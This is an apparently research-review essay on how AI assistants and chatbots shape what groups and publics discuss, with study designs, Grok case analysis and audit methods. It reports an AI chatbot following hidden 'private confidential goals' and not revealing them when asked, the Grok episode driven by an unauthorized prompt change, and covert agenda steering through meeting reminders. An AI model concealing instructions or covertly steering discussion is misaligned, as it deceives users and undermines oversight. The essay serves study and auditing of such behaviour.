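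The study can't show which feature of the layouts mattered, because Roundtable gave the agent the most presence and the participants the least control, while Breakout did the reverse. In Peripheral, most pairs who invited the agent to the table left it there, so that layout became something like Roundtable. A follow-up could move the agent's picture without changing when the agent may speak, and add pairs who have no agent.

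### Trust, identity or role?

The puzzle teams rated their trust in the assistant only at the end. A better test would randomise trust beforehand. In a practice round, the assistant could give half the teams three wrong clues out of four and the other half three right ones. All teams would then get the same clues in the real task. If the distrustful teams still switched topics as often as the others, the case that the assistant can influence teams without their trust would be much stronger.

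The evidence is better on whether people need to know that the speaker is an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label lowered this by 1.0 point compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 points lower to 0.8 points higher, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about 30% of the effect. Of the people given no author, 39% thought a person had written the message and 31% thought an AI had.

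A group cooperation game gave a similar result. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), labeling one member an AI changed people's contributions by less than 5% of the amount they could give, according to an equivalence test. But players saw only the group's combined result, so they had little reason to think about any one member. In online discussions, the AI label made no significant difference in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, though the estimates were imprecise.

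Labels may matter more for wording. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, describe an experiment by Pearson and colleagues in which people reused a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as basic rather than advanced. They explain such results by saying that people try to make themselves understood by a less capable partner. That explanation hardly applied to the puzzle teams, who were talking to each other and copied the robotic voice less than the human-sounding one.

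What an AI writes can matter apart from whether it is labeled as an AI. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people described images to a partner, and 59% of those paired with an AI prompted to seem human believed it was human. These human-AI pairs still shared fewer words than pairs of humans did (*p* = 0.004). Some of the gap may come from people who didn't believe the AI was human, but the way the AI described things probably mattered too.

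On present evidence, people's knowing that a speaker is an AI probably doesn't much change its influence on what they discuss. The speaker's role is a more likely cause of that influence. ArgumentBot had more effect as a moderator than as a participant when neither was labelled as an AI, although the moderator's messages were also highlighted in orange. The Puzzle Master's role gave people a good reason to listen, and a human quizmaster reading the same clues might well have redirected the teams just as much.

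## Measuring the effect in public discussion and deployed systems

Researchers can test an assistant by giving it to twenty teams and leaving another twenty without one, but they can't split a country's conversation that way because people who see a post talk to people who didn't. King and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of news outlets by randomising weeks instead of people. The study involved no AI, but it is the best model available for testing whether a public AI account changes what people discuss.

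### A coin toss between two weeks

The researchers recruited 48 mostly small outlets, and ran each experiment in five steps:

1. They chose a broad policy area, such as immigration, and two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news about it. They would not use a week with a presidential speech on immigration, for example.
2. Two to five outlets agreed on a subject within that area and wrote about one article each.
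3. A coin toss decided in which of the two weeks the outlets would publish, usually starting on a Tuesday.
4. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject.
5. The researchers counted Twitter posts about the policy area on six days of each week, using software trained on posts that people had labelled.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise, because neighbouring weeks have similar running stories and similar numbers of users. The coin toss keeps unpredictable events from biasing the comparison, because a surprise court ruling is as likely to fall in one week as in the other. A week was long enough for most of the effect to fade, as page views of the articles fell by 95.7% between the first day and the sixth. Because the experiment used only quiet weeks, its result applies only to quiet weeks.

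The outlets published an average of 7.72 articles in the policy area in control weeks and 10.66 in treated weeks, so each experiment added about three articles. King and colleagues estimate that this raised discussion of the policy area by 13,166 posts, or 62.7% of one day's normal volume. The extra posts were spread over six days, so discussion was about 10% higher on an average day.

Those posts could be about anything in the policy area. If the articles covered demonstrations for one immigration bill, a post about border walls counted too. Posts about the articles' specific subject rose far more in proportion, by 454% on the first day and 123% on the sixth, but the increase was only about 570 posts. More than 95% of the extra discussion was therefore about something else in the same area. The 570 posts are the closer equivalent of uptake. The rest may come from people who moved on to related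 subjects, but such a broad count also picks up more unrelated news.

The results varied widely between experiments. On the first day, the median experiment had about 5% more posts in the treated week than in the control week, but at least a quarter of experiments had fewer. In the most extreme experiment, the treated week had ten times as many posts as the control week. Leaving out each outlet's experiments in turn changed the average little, so it doesn't depend on any single experiment. Bots wrote 28 of the 200 posts the researchers checked by hand, but were equally common in treated and control weeks.

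### Stopping at 35 experiments

Each experiment was expensive, so the researchers didn't fix the number of experiments in advance. They began testing the results after 13 experiments and planned to stop when the effect over the first three days, on the policy area and the specific subject together, had a *p*-value of 0.05 or less at three sample sizes in a row. They stopped at 35, after 18 months.

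The researchers checked this rule's false positive rate by applying it to 10,000 simulated data sets with no effect. The joint test stayed within the 5% limit, but some tests of a single outcome over the first few days exceeded it.

A rule like this also tends to stop a study when the estimate happens to be high, so 62.7% may be too large. King and colleagues say a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. Their study is good evidence that a few small outlets can get more people talking about a subject, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

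### More talk without changed minds

By the end of the week, the balance of opinion in the posts had moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. This could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if people who already agreed with the articles posted more.

Anand and colleagues measured individual readers' views directly, on the German news site Focus Online. In their crime experiment, with 3,251 participants, some visitors saw a copy of the homepage with a true story that crime had fallen, and others saw one with a false story that it had risen. They answered three questions when they tried to leave the page. Of those who saw the true story, 68.5% said crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. When the stories appeared as sponsored content from an unknown site, the gap was still 23.7 percentage points. The stories had almost no effect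 on how safe people felt at night or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on three other subjects gave similar results.

These results are some evidence against the idea that whoever sets the topic also sets the opinion. But readers saw one page once, and the researchers didn't measure discussion. Both versions of the story were about crime, so comparing them can't show whether the site made readers think about crime more than they otherwise would have.

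### Replacing the outlets with an AI account

The news design works because outlets often don't mind which of two weeks they publish an article in. An AI account that posts on its own initiative could be just as flexible. Its operator would list topics that can wait, pair up quiet weeks, and toss a coin to decide which week the account raises each topic. To measure spillover, researchers would count human posts about that specific topic, excluding replies to the account and reposts of its messages.

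The main obstacle is time. King and colleagues needed 35 pairs of weeks to detect the effect of about three articles. Detecting an effect half as large would take roughly four times as many, or 140 pairs, which would last more than five years if run one after another. Testing several unrelated topics at once would shorten the study.

An account that replies inside threads gives researchers many more units to randomise. When somebody asks it about a city's budget, software could randomly choose whether the answer mentions bus fares or library closures, both true and relevant. Researchers could then compare what people discuss next across thousands of such threads. This would measure only the effect inside the thread, and users who take part in several threads would slightly contaminate the result. A platform could combine the two designs by making bus fares more likely to be chosen in randomly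 selected weeks. If people outside those threads discussed bus fares more in those weeks, the effect would have spread.

### How often people call Grok and see its replies

The largest example is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Since March 2025, people on X (formerly Twitter) have been able to call Grok into a public thread by tagging it. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million such calls in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusual because calls jumped at about the time Grok's account posted a popular marketing video. The median rate between August and November was about 21,000 calls an hour, or 3.5 million a week. Grok answered about 62% of the calls.

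Most of Grok's replies reach few people. In a sample of 41,735 interactions, half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304. About 57% of Grok's replies got no reply. The audience was small partly because users called Grok a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most readers had moved on. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found a similarly small audience in spring 2025, with a median of 44 views.

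Grok wrote at least 13,000 replies an hour, and the average reply had 147 views. A topic that it mentioned in every reply would therefore get nearly two million views an hour.

Samples of Grok's replies can differ widely in how many likes the replies receive. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 threads, in which Grok's replies averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in the sample that Mei and colleagues used. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour busy or controversial threads. An estimate of Grok's influence based on their data would probably come from threads with unusually large audiences.

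A bigger problem for causal estimates is that users decide when to call Grok and what to ask, so a thread with Grok in it differs from one without it even before Grok replies. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 corrections of false claims, half made directly and half through Grok. Within a day, 72% of the direct corrections drew a personal attack, while none of those made through Grok did. Grok may have calmed people down, but users who ask a chatbot to check a claim may also be more polite than users who correct a stranger themselves.

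### The Grok episode of 14 May 2025

For a few hours on one Wednesday, Grok answered unrelated questions by bringing up the supposed mass killing of white farmers in South Africa. Ars Technica's *xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025) describes these replies, including one to a user who had asked about the salary of the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) calls the claim of mass killing false. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* (2025), an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic.

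This looks like a *natural experiment*, an event outside researchers' control that exposes some people to a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. People discussing a pitcher's salary were unlikely to bring up South African farms on their own, so a later discussion of farms in that thread would be hard to explain without Grok. In this respect the episode is better evidence than Grok's ordinary replies, because in those the user has already picked the subject.

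The comparison is much weaker across X as a whole, because the US government had granted refugee status to dozens of white South Africans earlier that week and Musk was posting about the issue on the same day. Discussion of it would probably have risen even if Grok had not brought it up.

Reports of the fault spread the subject further. Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* (2025) mentions that users posted screenshots of the strange replies, and news sites repeated the phrase in their headlines. Some posts and articles probably reached far more people than the replies did. Ars Technica searched for the replies and found dozens, if not hundreds. If there were 500 and each got 147 views, the average that Mei and colleagues found later that year, they had about 73,500 views in total. Two screenshots, each with the median audience of a thread's opening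 post, would together have had more.

The fault caused the extra talk that came from the coverage, but people were reacting to a chatbot that had malfunctioned. A well-behaved assistant that mentions a topic in passing won't make the news, so combining this talk with talk prompted by the mentions themselves would greatly exaggerate the effect of an ordinary AI mention.

A better estimate would compare threads on unrelated subjects in which Grok brought up South Africa with similar threads from the same hours in which it answered normally. The invented figures below are human posts per thread in the six hours after Grok's reply.

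| | Grok raised South Africa | Grok answered normally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts about South Africa itself | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Posts to Grok or about its odd reply | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

Counting every post would give an effect of 0.37 posts per thread. The relevant spillover is 0.08 posts per thread, because in most of the other posts people are asking Grok what is wrong with it.

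Researchers would need four kinds of data for this:

- All of Grok's replies from those hours, including deleted ones, with exact times. They would also need the users' questions, because some people ask Grok about "white genocide" themselves.
- The number of views of each reply, since a thread in which nobody saw it was barely treated.
- The human posts in each thread before and after Grok's reply, to check that nobody had mentioned South Africa already.
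- The times of the first screenshots and news reports, so that the analysis can focus on the hours before most users had heard about the fault.

Researchers would also have to find out why Grok raised the subject in some threads and not others. If particular words in a question prompted Grok to raise it, the normal threads might not be a fair comparison. The starting time is also uncertain by an hour, because xAI gave it in Pacific Standard Time, but California was on daylight time in May.

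Deletion is the hardest problem to fix. Platformer reports that many of the replies were deleted within hours. These may well have been the most visible ones, in which case the remaining replies would be a poor sample. Bobek and colleagues sampled Grok's replies throughout that period, but their final data average about 85 replies an hour, which would be a few hundred for the whole fault. They also dropped any exchange they couldn't retrieve in full. The threads collected by Migliarini and colleagues cover that month too, but the team released only identification numbers, so anyone who downloads the posts now will miss the deleted ones. X is the most likely to have a complete record.

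Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the episode's effect on what people discussed. None of the Grok studies described here attempted one, and Mei and colleagues' sample begins three months after the episode. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised images made with Grok, noted in November 2026 that researchers still lacked a systematic understanding of the harms from putting the chatbot on X.

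Later changes to Grok may be easier to study. NPR reports that xAI removed an instruction from Grok's prompt in July 2025 after a wave of offensive replies. That scandal also drew heavy coverage, so it has the same weakness as the May episode. But xAI promised after the May episode to publish Grok's instructions. If it dates every change, researchers could look for a minor edit that made Grok mention some subject more often but drew no coverage.

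### Three countries first, Australia later

Companies often release a feature in some places before others, which gives researchers a comparison without an experiment. Change.org, a petition site, introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, collected 1.5 million petitions and used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the first three countries with changes in Australia.

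Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike, with their average similarity rising by 0.056 from 0.240. A shared style can also make texts more similar, and verbs like "implement" and "establish" became much more common in the titles, so the increase doesn't show that people took up the same causes.

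The tool didn't make petitions more successful. The share of petitions that got at least one comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3).

The text effects are too large to be a coincidence, but the result for comments depends more on Australia being a good control. The researchers left out 26 weeks of testing before the full release, so the comparison requires the countries to have stayed on parallel paths for about nine months, not just eleven weeks. Australia also held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which could have changed how Australians used a petition site. A second analysis that added New Zealand and India as controls gave consistent results, which makes the reliance on Australia less of a worry.

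Access to the tool is a different treatment from an AI mention. Corpus and colleagues estimate that the tool wrote over half of the petitions in places where it was available, so their results average over people who used it and people who didn't. If exactly half used it, and access changed nothing for the others, the average effect on users would be twice the average effect of access. Studying access is more reliable than comparing users with non-users, because users didn't choose their country's release date. People who want help with writing probably write differently anyway, which would distort a comparison based on use.

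A company could test a meeting assistant in the same way by switching it on in one office eleven weeks before another. The difference between the offices would include everything the assistant changed, such as time spent asking it questions, or people preparing less because it takes notes. To isolate the effect of naming the supplier contract, the company would still have to randomise whether the assistant mentions it.

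The petition tool also served people who had already chosen a cause and asked for help, so it provides evidence about direct use. Any effect on readers who never used the tool would have to appear in their comments and signatures.

### Does AI search concentrate attention or spread it?

If millions of people get their news from the same AI system, they might all read about the same few subjects. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from an experiment by The Washington Post. Between 1 October and 7 November 2024, the newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to one of two versions of its search page when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw ordinary results. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above those results, with links to up to five articles.

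The researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics, and called the 14 that reached the most control readers the "shared core". They counted both the articles readers opened and the AI answers shown to them. The *effective number of topics* measures how widely this consumption is spread across topics. It is 4 for someone who divides their reading equally among four topics, and lower if one of the four dominates.

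| | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption per reader (articles and answers) | 1.36 | 2.48 |
| Consumption of shared-core topics per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Effective number of topics, average reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics, whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Share of the whole audience's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 41.1% | 36.7% |

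By these measures, AI search spread attention. It also gave readers more in common, because consumption of the shared core rose by 69%. Total consumption rose faster, by 82%, so the core's share of the total fell from about 50% to 46%.

Much of the change comes from how Lee and colleagues counted answers. They counted every answer shown on the screen as read, and gave it the average topics of the articles it cited. An answer with five sources can therefore cover several topics, even if the reader scrolls past it. When they counted only opened articles, individual readers' attention was no more spread out than in the control group. The share of readers who opened an article on a core topic fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%.

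Some of the result holds despite this objection. Across the whole audience, the articles people opened were still less concentrated and tended towards less popular topics. Readers with AI answers often clicked the cited sources, which covered a broader set of topics than the other articles they opened.

The assignment also has a weakness, because the newspaper changed the proportion of readers who got AI answers from day to day. Readers who arrived on different days faced very different news, as the study period included the US presidential election on 5 November. The study's significance tests allow for this by reshuffling group labels only among people who first searched on the same day. Small differences between the groups before their first search were also statistically significant, though adjusting for them barely changed the estimates.

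"Collective attention" in this study means what an audience reads, and all the readers had typed in a search. Nobody measured what they talked about afterwards. The newspaper could start by checking whether readers who get AI answers raise the cited topics more often in its comment sections.

### Comparing the designs

Studies of public discussion have to choose between wide reach and many independent units. The news experiments were designed to shift a national conversation and had 35 pairs of weeks to compare. The search experiment had tens of thousands of readers but followed each one separately, so it could not detect whether one reader influenced another. The Grok row in the table describes an estimate that someone could make.

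| Study | What varied, and how | Outcome | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Week of publication, by coin toss | Twitter posts on a policy area and a specific subject | Few experiments with very different results, so the size is uncertain |
| Anand and colleagues | True or false story on a news page, at random | Knowledge, attitudes and policy preferences | One brief exposure, and no measure of discussion |
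| Grok episode | Off-topic replies after a change to the prompt, not at random | Human posts about South Africa in the same threads | Other news, reports of the fault and deleted replies |
| Corpus and colleagues | Date of access to an AI writing tool, by country | Petition text, comments and signatures | One main control country |
| Lee and colleagues | AI answers above search results, by reader | Topics that readers opened or had on screen | Unread answers count as consumption |

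## What the findings imply for AI that people do not address

Facilitator, in Microsoft Teams, is one of the assistants that speak up in groups without being asked. Microsoft says it posts the agenda in the meeting chat, asks for goals if it finds no agenda, ticks off topics once people start discussing them and lists open questions. Microsoft's *Facilitator proactively detects and resolves knowledge gaps in meetings* (2026) announces that, starting in February 2027, Facilitator will also search the web and post an answer when someone asks a factual question and nobody replies. Microsoft expects this to happen less than once per meeting.

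Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a shared assistant for Slack channels. In its optional "ambient" mode, it flags information from other channels and follows up on threads that have gone quiet. OpenAI tried group chats in which ChatGPT chose when to speak, but its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* says that nobody has been able to start a new one since 9 July 2026.

Other AI text appears beside a conversation. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of YouTube's video summaries and the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses Grok. A reader may ask for the explanation, but the person who wrote the post did not, and neither did anyone who later argues with that reader.

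### Why safeguards for the user can miss the group

Most safeguards protect people in their own dealings with an AI. They ensure that users agree to use it, can override its suggestions and know that it is an AI. Riedl and colleagues call these protections "necessary but insufficient", because an AI can change how people work together without taking any decision away from them.

Suppose the organiser of the product meeting turns on an assistant, which posts in the chat that the supplier contract is still unsigned. One colleague reads this and raises the contract aloud. Another, who hasn't opened the chat, then spends ten minutes discussing the contract instead of the price.

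The second colleague never agreed to anything. In Teams, only organisers and presenters can turn Facilitator on or off, though every participant from inside the organisation can see its output. Overriding the assistant doesn't help, because its reminder was true and contained no recommendation, and removing the assistant afterwards doesn't recover the ten minutes. Disclosure didn't reach the second colleague, who never saw the chat message with the AI label. Even people who see such labels seem to be influenced about as much as those who don't.

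This argument doesn't depend on experiments, but only experiments can show how much it matters, and the evidence from Riedl and colleagues is narrower than their conclusion. The puzzle teams worked for only 40 minutes and expected clues from an AI. Neither experiment measured the speech of anyone who had no contact with the AI. Every member of a puzzle team heard every clue, and in the customer-service experiment the researchers analysed what the chatbot's users said but not what the interviewers said. User-level safeguards miss the colleague with the closed chat window most completely, and nobody has yet tested that case.

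### Steering an agenda without arguing

Suppose the team leader has settled on a price and would rather not discuss it again. The leader sets up the assistant to remind people about the contract, the launch date and the bug. Each reminder is true, fairly useful and free of argument, so neither a fact-checker nor a test for persuasion would flag it. If the reminders take up the whole meeting, the team never discusses the price, and it stays as it is.

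The company that makes the assistant could do the same through hidden instructions, and so could an administrator who chooses what the assistant can read. Claude Tag's administrators, for example, set its data sources for each channel. An assistant that can read sales figures but not customer complaints is unlikely to bring up complaints, even if nobody intended that.

Such an instruction is easy to hide. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) added one paragraph to a chatbot's instructions under the heading "Private confidential goals". The paragraph directed the chatbot to bring up universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, money or taxes. In simulated exchanges, the platform's default model did not reveal the instruction when the researchers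 asked about it.

These findings don't show that anyone has steered a real meeting this way, or that a product team would follow reminders as readily as the puzzle teams followed clues. A human chair can also steer a meeting by choosing its topics, but colleagues know who the chair is and can ask why the price isn't on the agenda. If AI systems in a thousand companies followed the same hidden instruction, each team would see only its own meetings, and a missing topic would look like an oversight.

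### Raising neglected points

The same effect can help a group. ArgumentBot, for example, raised arguments that people had missed. It is less clear that more complete discussions lead to better decisions.

In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, where groups chose a city for a sporting event, GPT-4o's facilitation spread the discussion more evenly across the three cities. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 39% of unaided groups. But 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that chance could explain. Lack of information was only part of the problem, because 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city if they had added up the pros and cons they mentioned.

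Córdova and colleagues found that groups with a model made better decisions in a hiring task, but extra information may not be the main reason. When the model wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 facts about the best candidate that only one of them had known, compared with 1.7 in groups without a model. When it wrote to each member privately, the average was 1.9, which was not significantly higher than 1.7, yet these groups decided as well as those that received messages together. Both versions also made unanimous votes much more likely, and a group's decision could count as right only if it was unanimous. Part of the improvement may therefore come from groups agreeing more often.

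The tasks also differed. Everyone in the city experiment started with information that favoured the same wrong city, while the members of each hiring group started with different favourites. Getting people to talk more is probably less effective at correcting a mistake they all share.

This use differs from the team leader's in the rule for choosing topics and in whether the group knows that rule. A team can read the rule "raise something nobody has mentioned" and check it against the transcript. Publishing the leader's rule, "keep them off the price", would defeat its purpose.

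### From attention to opinion

The experiment by Velez and colleagues is another reason not to assume that an AI that gets people talking about a subject will also change what they think about it. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot followed a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of basic income, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 used the ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

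| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot had few chances to intervene. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered the subject.

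The small overall effect, 0.034, is not fully explained by how rarely people heard the assigned argument. The hidden instruction raised the share who heard it at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on people who heard the argument because of the instruction, which is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose chats offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

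The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. In a side experiment about social media, an effect of 0.17 standard deviations fell to 0.10 within three weeks. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey on basic income four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. The gap between 1 and 21 points might have narrowed in those four weeks.

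This experiment does not show whether a chatbot affects what groups discuss, because the chats were private and the surveys measured each person's own opinion. Someone could have started bringing up basic income at dinner every week without changing their mind, and the surveys would not have detected it. The chatbot could also bring up the topic only after a user raised a related subject, while a meeting assistant can post a reminder to the whole team at any time.

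An AI can also affect a decision without changing anyone's opinion. If the assistant's reminders keep the team from discussing the price, the price stays the same, even if most of the team would have voted to change it.

People in the covert group were less willing to keep using the chatbot, a drawback for its operator. They were also slightly more likely to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). A reminder that takes no side may be harder to notice, but nobody has tested this.

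### Biased edits and a model of their spread

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tsirtsis and colleagues combine measurements of AI-written text with a mathematical model of how opinions spread. Only the model supports the claim in the paper's title.

The researchers asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping the original meaning. Software then scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). One of Google's Gemma models shifted tweets towards "in favour" on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards "against" on atheism. Most of the other models showed similar patterns.

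They also recreated X's "Explain this post" feature from its published instructions and gave Grok 78 posts about abortion. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's statements supported it, compared with more than half when a post was pro-life. The researchers then removed the four guidelines one at a time and found that one, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", accounted for most of the gap. The posts dated from 2016, and another language model judged the stance of Grok's statements, so the exact percentages may not apply to X today. But the test shows that one sentence in an operator's instructions can bias the explanations readers see.

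No readers took part in these tests. To estimate the effect on opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model in which people repeatedly adjust their views to those around them:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λᵢ *x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at step *t*, λᵢ is how stubbornly they hold to their original view, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person *j*. The function *f* is the AI's edit, which turns what person *j* thinks into what others read.

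Suppose each edit moves an opinion a fraction 1 − *m* of the way towards a point that the AI favours. If everyone is equally stubborn and the total weight that others give to each person is the same, the shift in average opinion eventually settles at

long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)).

For example, if the average opinion is 0.40, the AI's favoured point is 0.60 and each edit covers a tenth of the distance between them, the one-off shift is 0.02. If λ is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and the long-run shift is 0.038. If λ is 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4/0.64, or about 0.6, and the long-run shift is 0.0125. The network therefore amplifies the AI's bias only if people are fairly open to each other's views.

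In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the long-run shift reached 8.9 times the one-off shift. The edits were based on the measurements, but the researchers drew users' opinions and stubbornness at random and assumed that 60% of users had an AI edit every post.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about how open people are to influence. With λ at 0.3, people give 70% of the weight to what others post, which is hard to reconcile with how little the voters moved after eight weeks of brief remarks. But people may trust their friends more than a chatbot. The model also doesn't cover agenda steering, because editing a post about abortion doesn't change its topic.

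### What a developer or auditor can do

The law is unlikely to require developers to test whether an assistant steers what groups discuss, so they would have to do so voluntarily. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that biased edits probably fall outside the risks that the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act require companies to address. A true, neutral reminder in a private meeting seems even less likely to be covered.

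| Step | What people have tried | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Log what the AI mentions | Anthropic gives Claude Tag's administrators a log of everything it has done | Also logging the topics it could have raised |
| Compare mention rates | Velez and colleagues replayed real messages under opposing instructions | Replaying meetings to compare topics |
| Randomise optional mentions | Researchers have randomised prompts in health apps | Doing this with a working team's assistant |
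| Measure uptake and displacement | Córdova and colleagues had people code the subject of 3,655 chat messages | Comparing talk after sent reminders with talk after withheld ones |
| Seek consent | Each of the group experiments by Córdova, Alsobay and their colleagues had every participant's consent | Getting it from whole teams at work |

A useful log records the AI's exact words, when it said them, who could see them, and its instructions at the time. It should also list the topics the AI was choosing between. Without that list, an auditor could count every reminder the AI gave about the contract and not notice that it never mentioned the price.

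To compare mention rates, an auditor can replay old conversations and see what the AI would say. Velez and colleagues did this because they wanted their chatbot to raise basic income equally often whether it was arguing for or against it. With the first draft of their instruction, the chatbot raised it in 20% of 40 conversations when arguing for it and 5% of 40 when arguing against. After they rewrote the instruction, the figures were 30% and 23% of 100 new messages. The imbalance was larger in live use, where the chatbot raised basic income in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when arguing for it and 1.8 when arguing against. The researchers found the worst of the imbalance through replays, but the replays were too short and too few to measure what remained. To detect a gap of five percentage points reliably, an auditor would need roughly 1,200 conversations for each version of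 the instructions.

Some topics deserve more reminders than others, so a difference between topics doesn't prove steering. It is better to replay the same meetings under the operator's instructions and under plain ones. These figures are invented:

| Share of meetings in which the AI raises the topic | Plain instructions | Operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 28% | 32% |
| Price | 24% | 8% |

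The operator should have to explain why the price came up less often. Comparing against the plain version shows what the operator's instructions changed, although the plain version isn't perfectly neutral because models have their own biases. An outside auditor who can't see the instructions could still replay the same meetings every month and look for sudden changes.

Mention rates don't show whether the reminders change what the group discusses. To find out, the developer could withhold a random quarter of the reminders that can safely wait, then compare uptake and displacement between the cases where it sent a reminder and those where it withheld one.

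Suppose the test shows that each reminder about the price adds two mentions of it. The operator's instructions removed 16 reminders per 100 meetings, so they prevented about 32 mentions, or about one every three meetings. An instruction can be clearly biased and still have little effect, particularly if the assistant seldom speaks.

An AI's own messages can inflate a count of a group's messages. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money between charities, and the total number of messages rose with an AI facilitator only because the facilitator added its own. Participants described the facilitated discussions as more inclusive, although the human members did not share turns more evenly. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor substitute for counting turns.

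Testing a team in secret would repeat the problem the audit is meant to find. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might see persuasive information, without naming the subject. A developer could similarly tell a team that the assistant will withhold some optional reminders at random for a month, and that researchers will count which topics people discuss. A meeting can be included only if everyone in it agrees, including guests, because the assistant can't withhold a reminder from only some of the people in the room. Employees may find it hard to refuse their manager, so someone else should ask them and keep their answers private.
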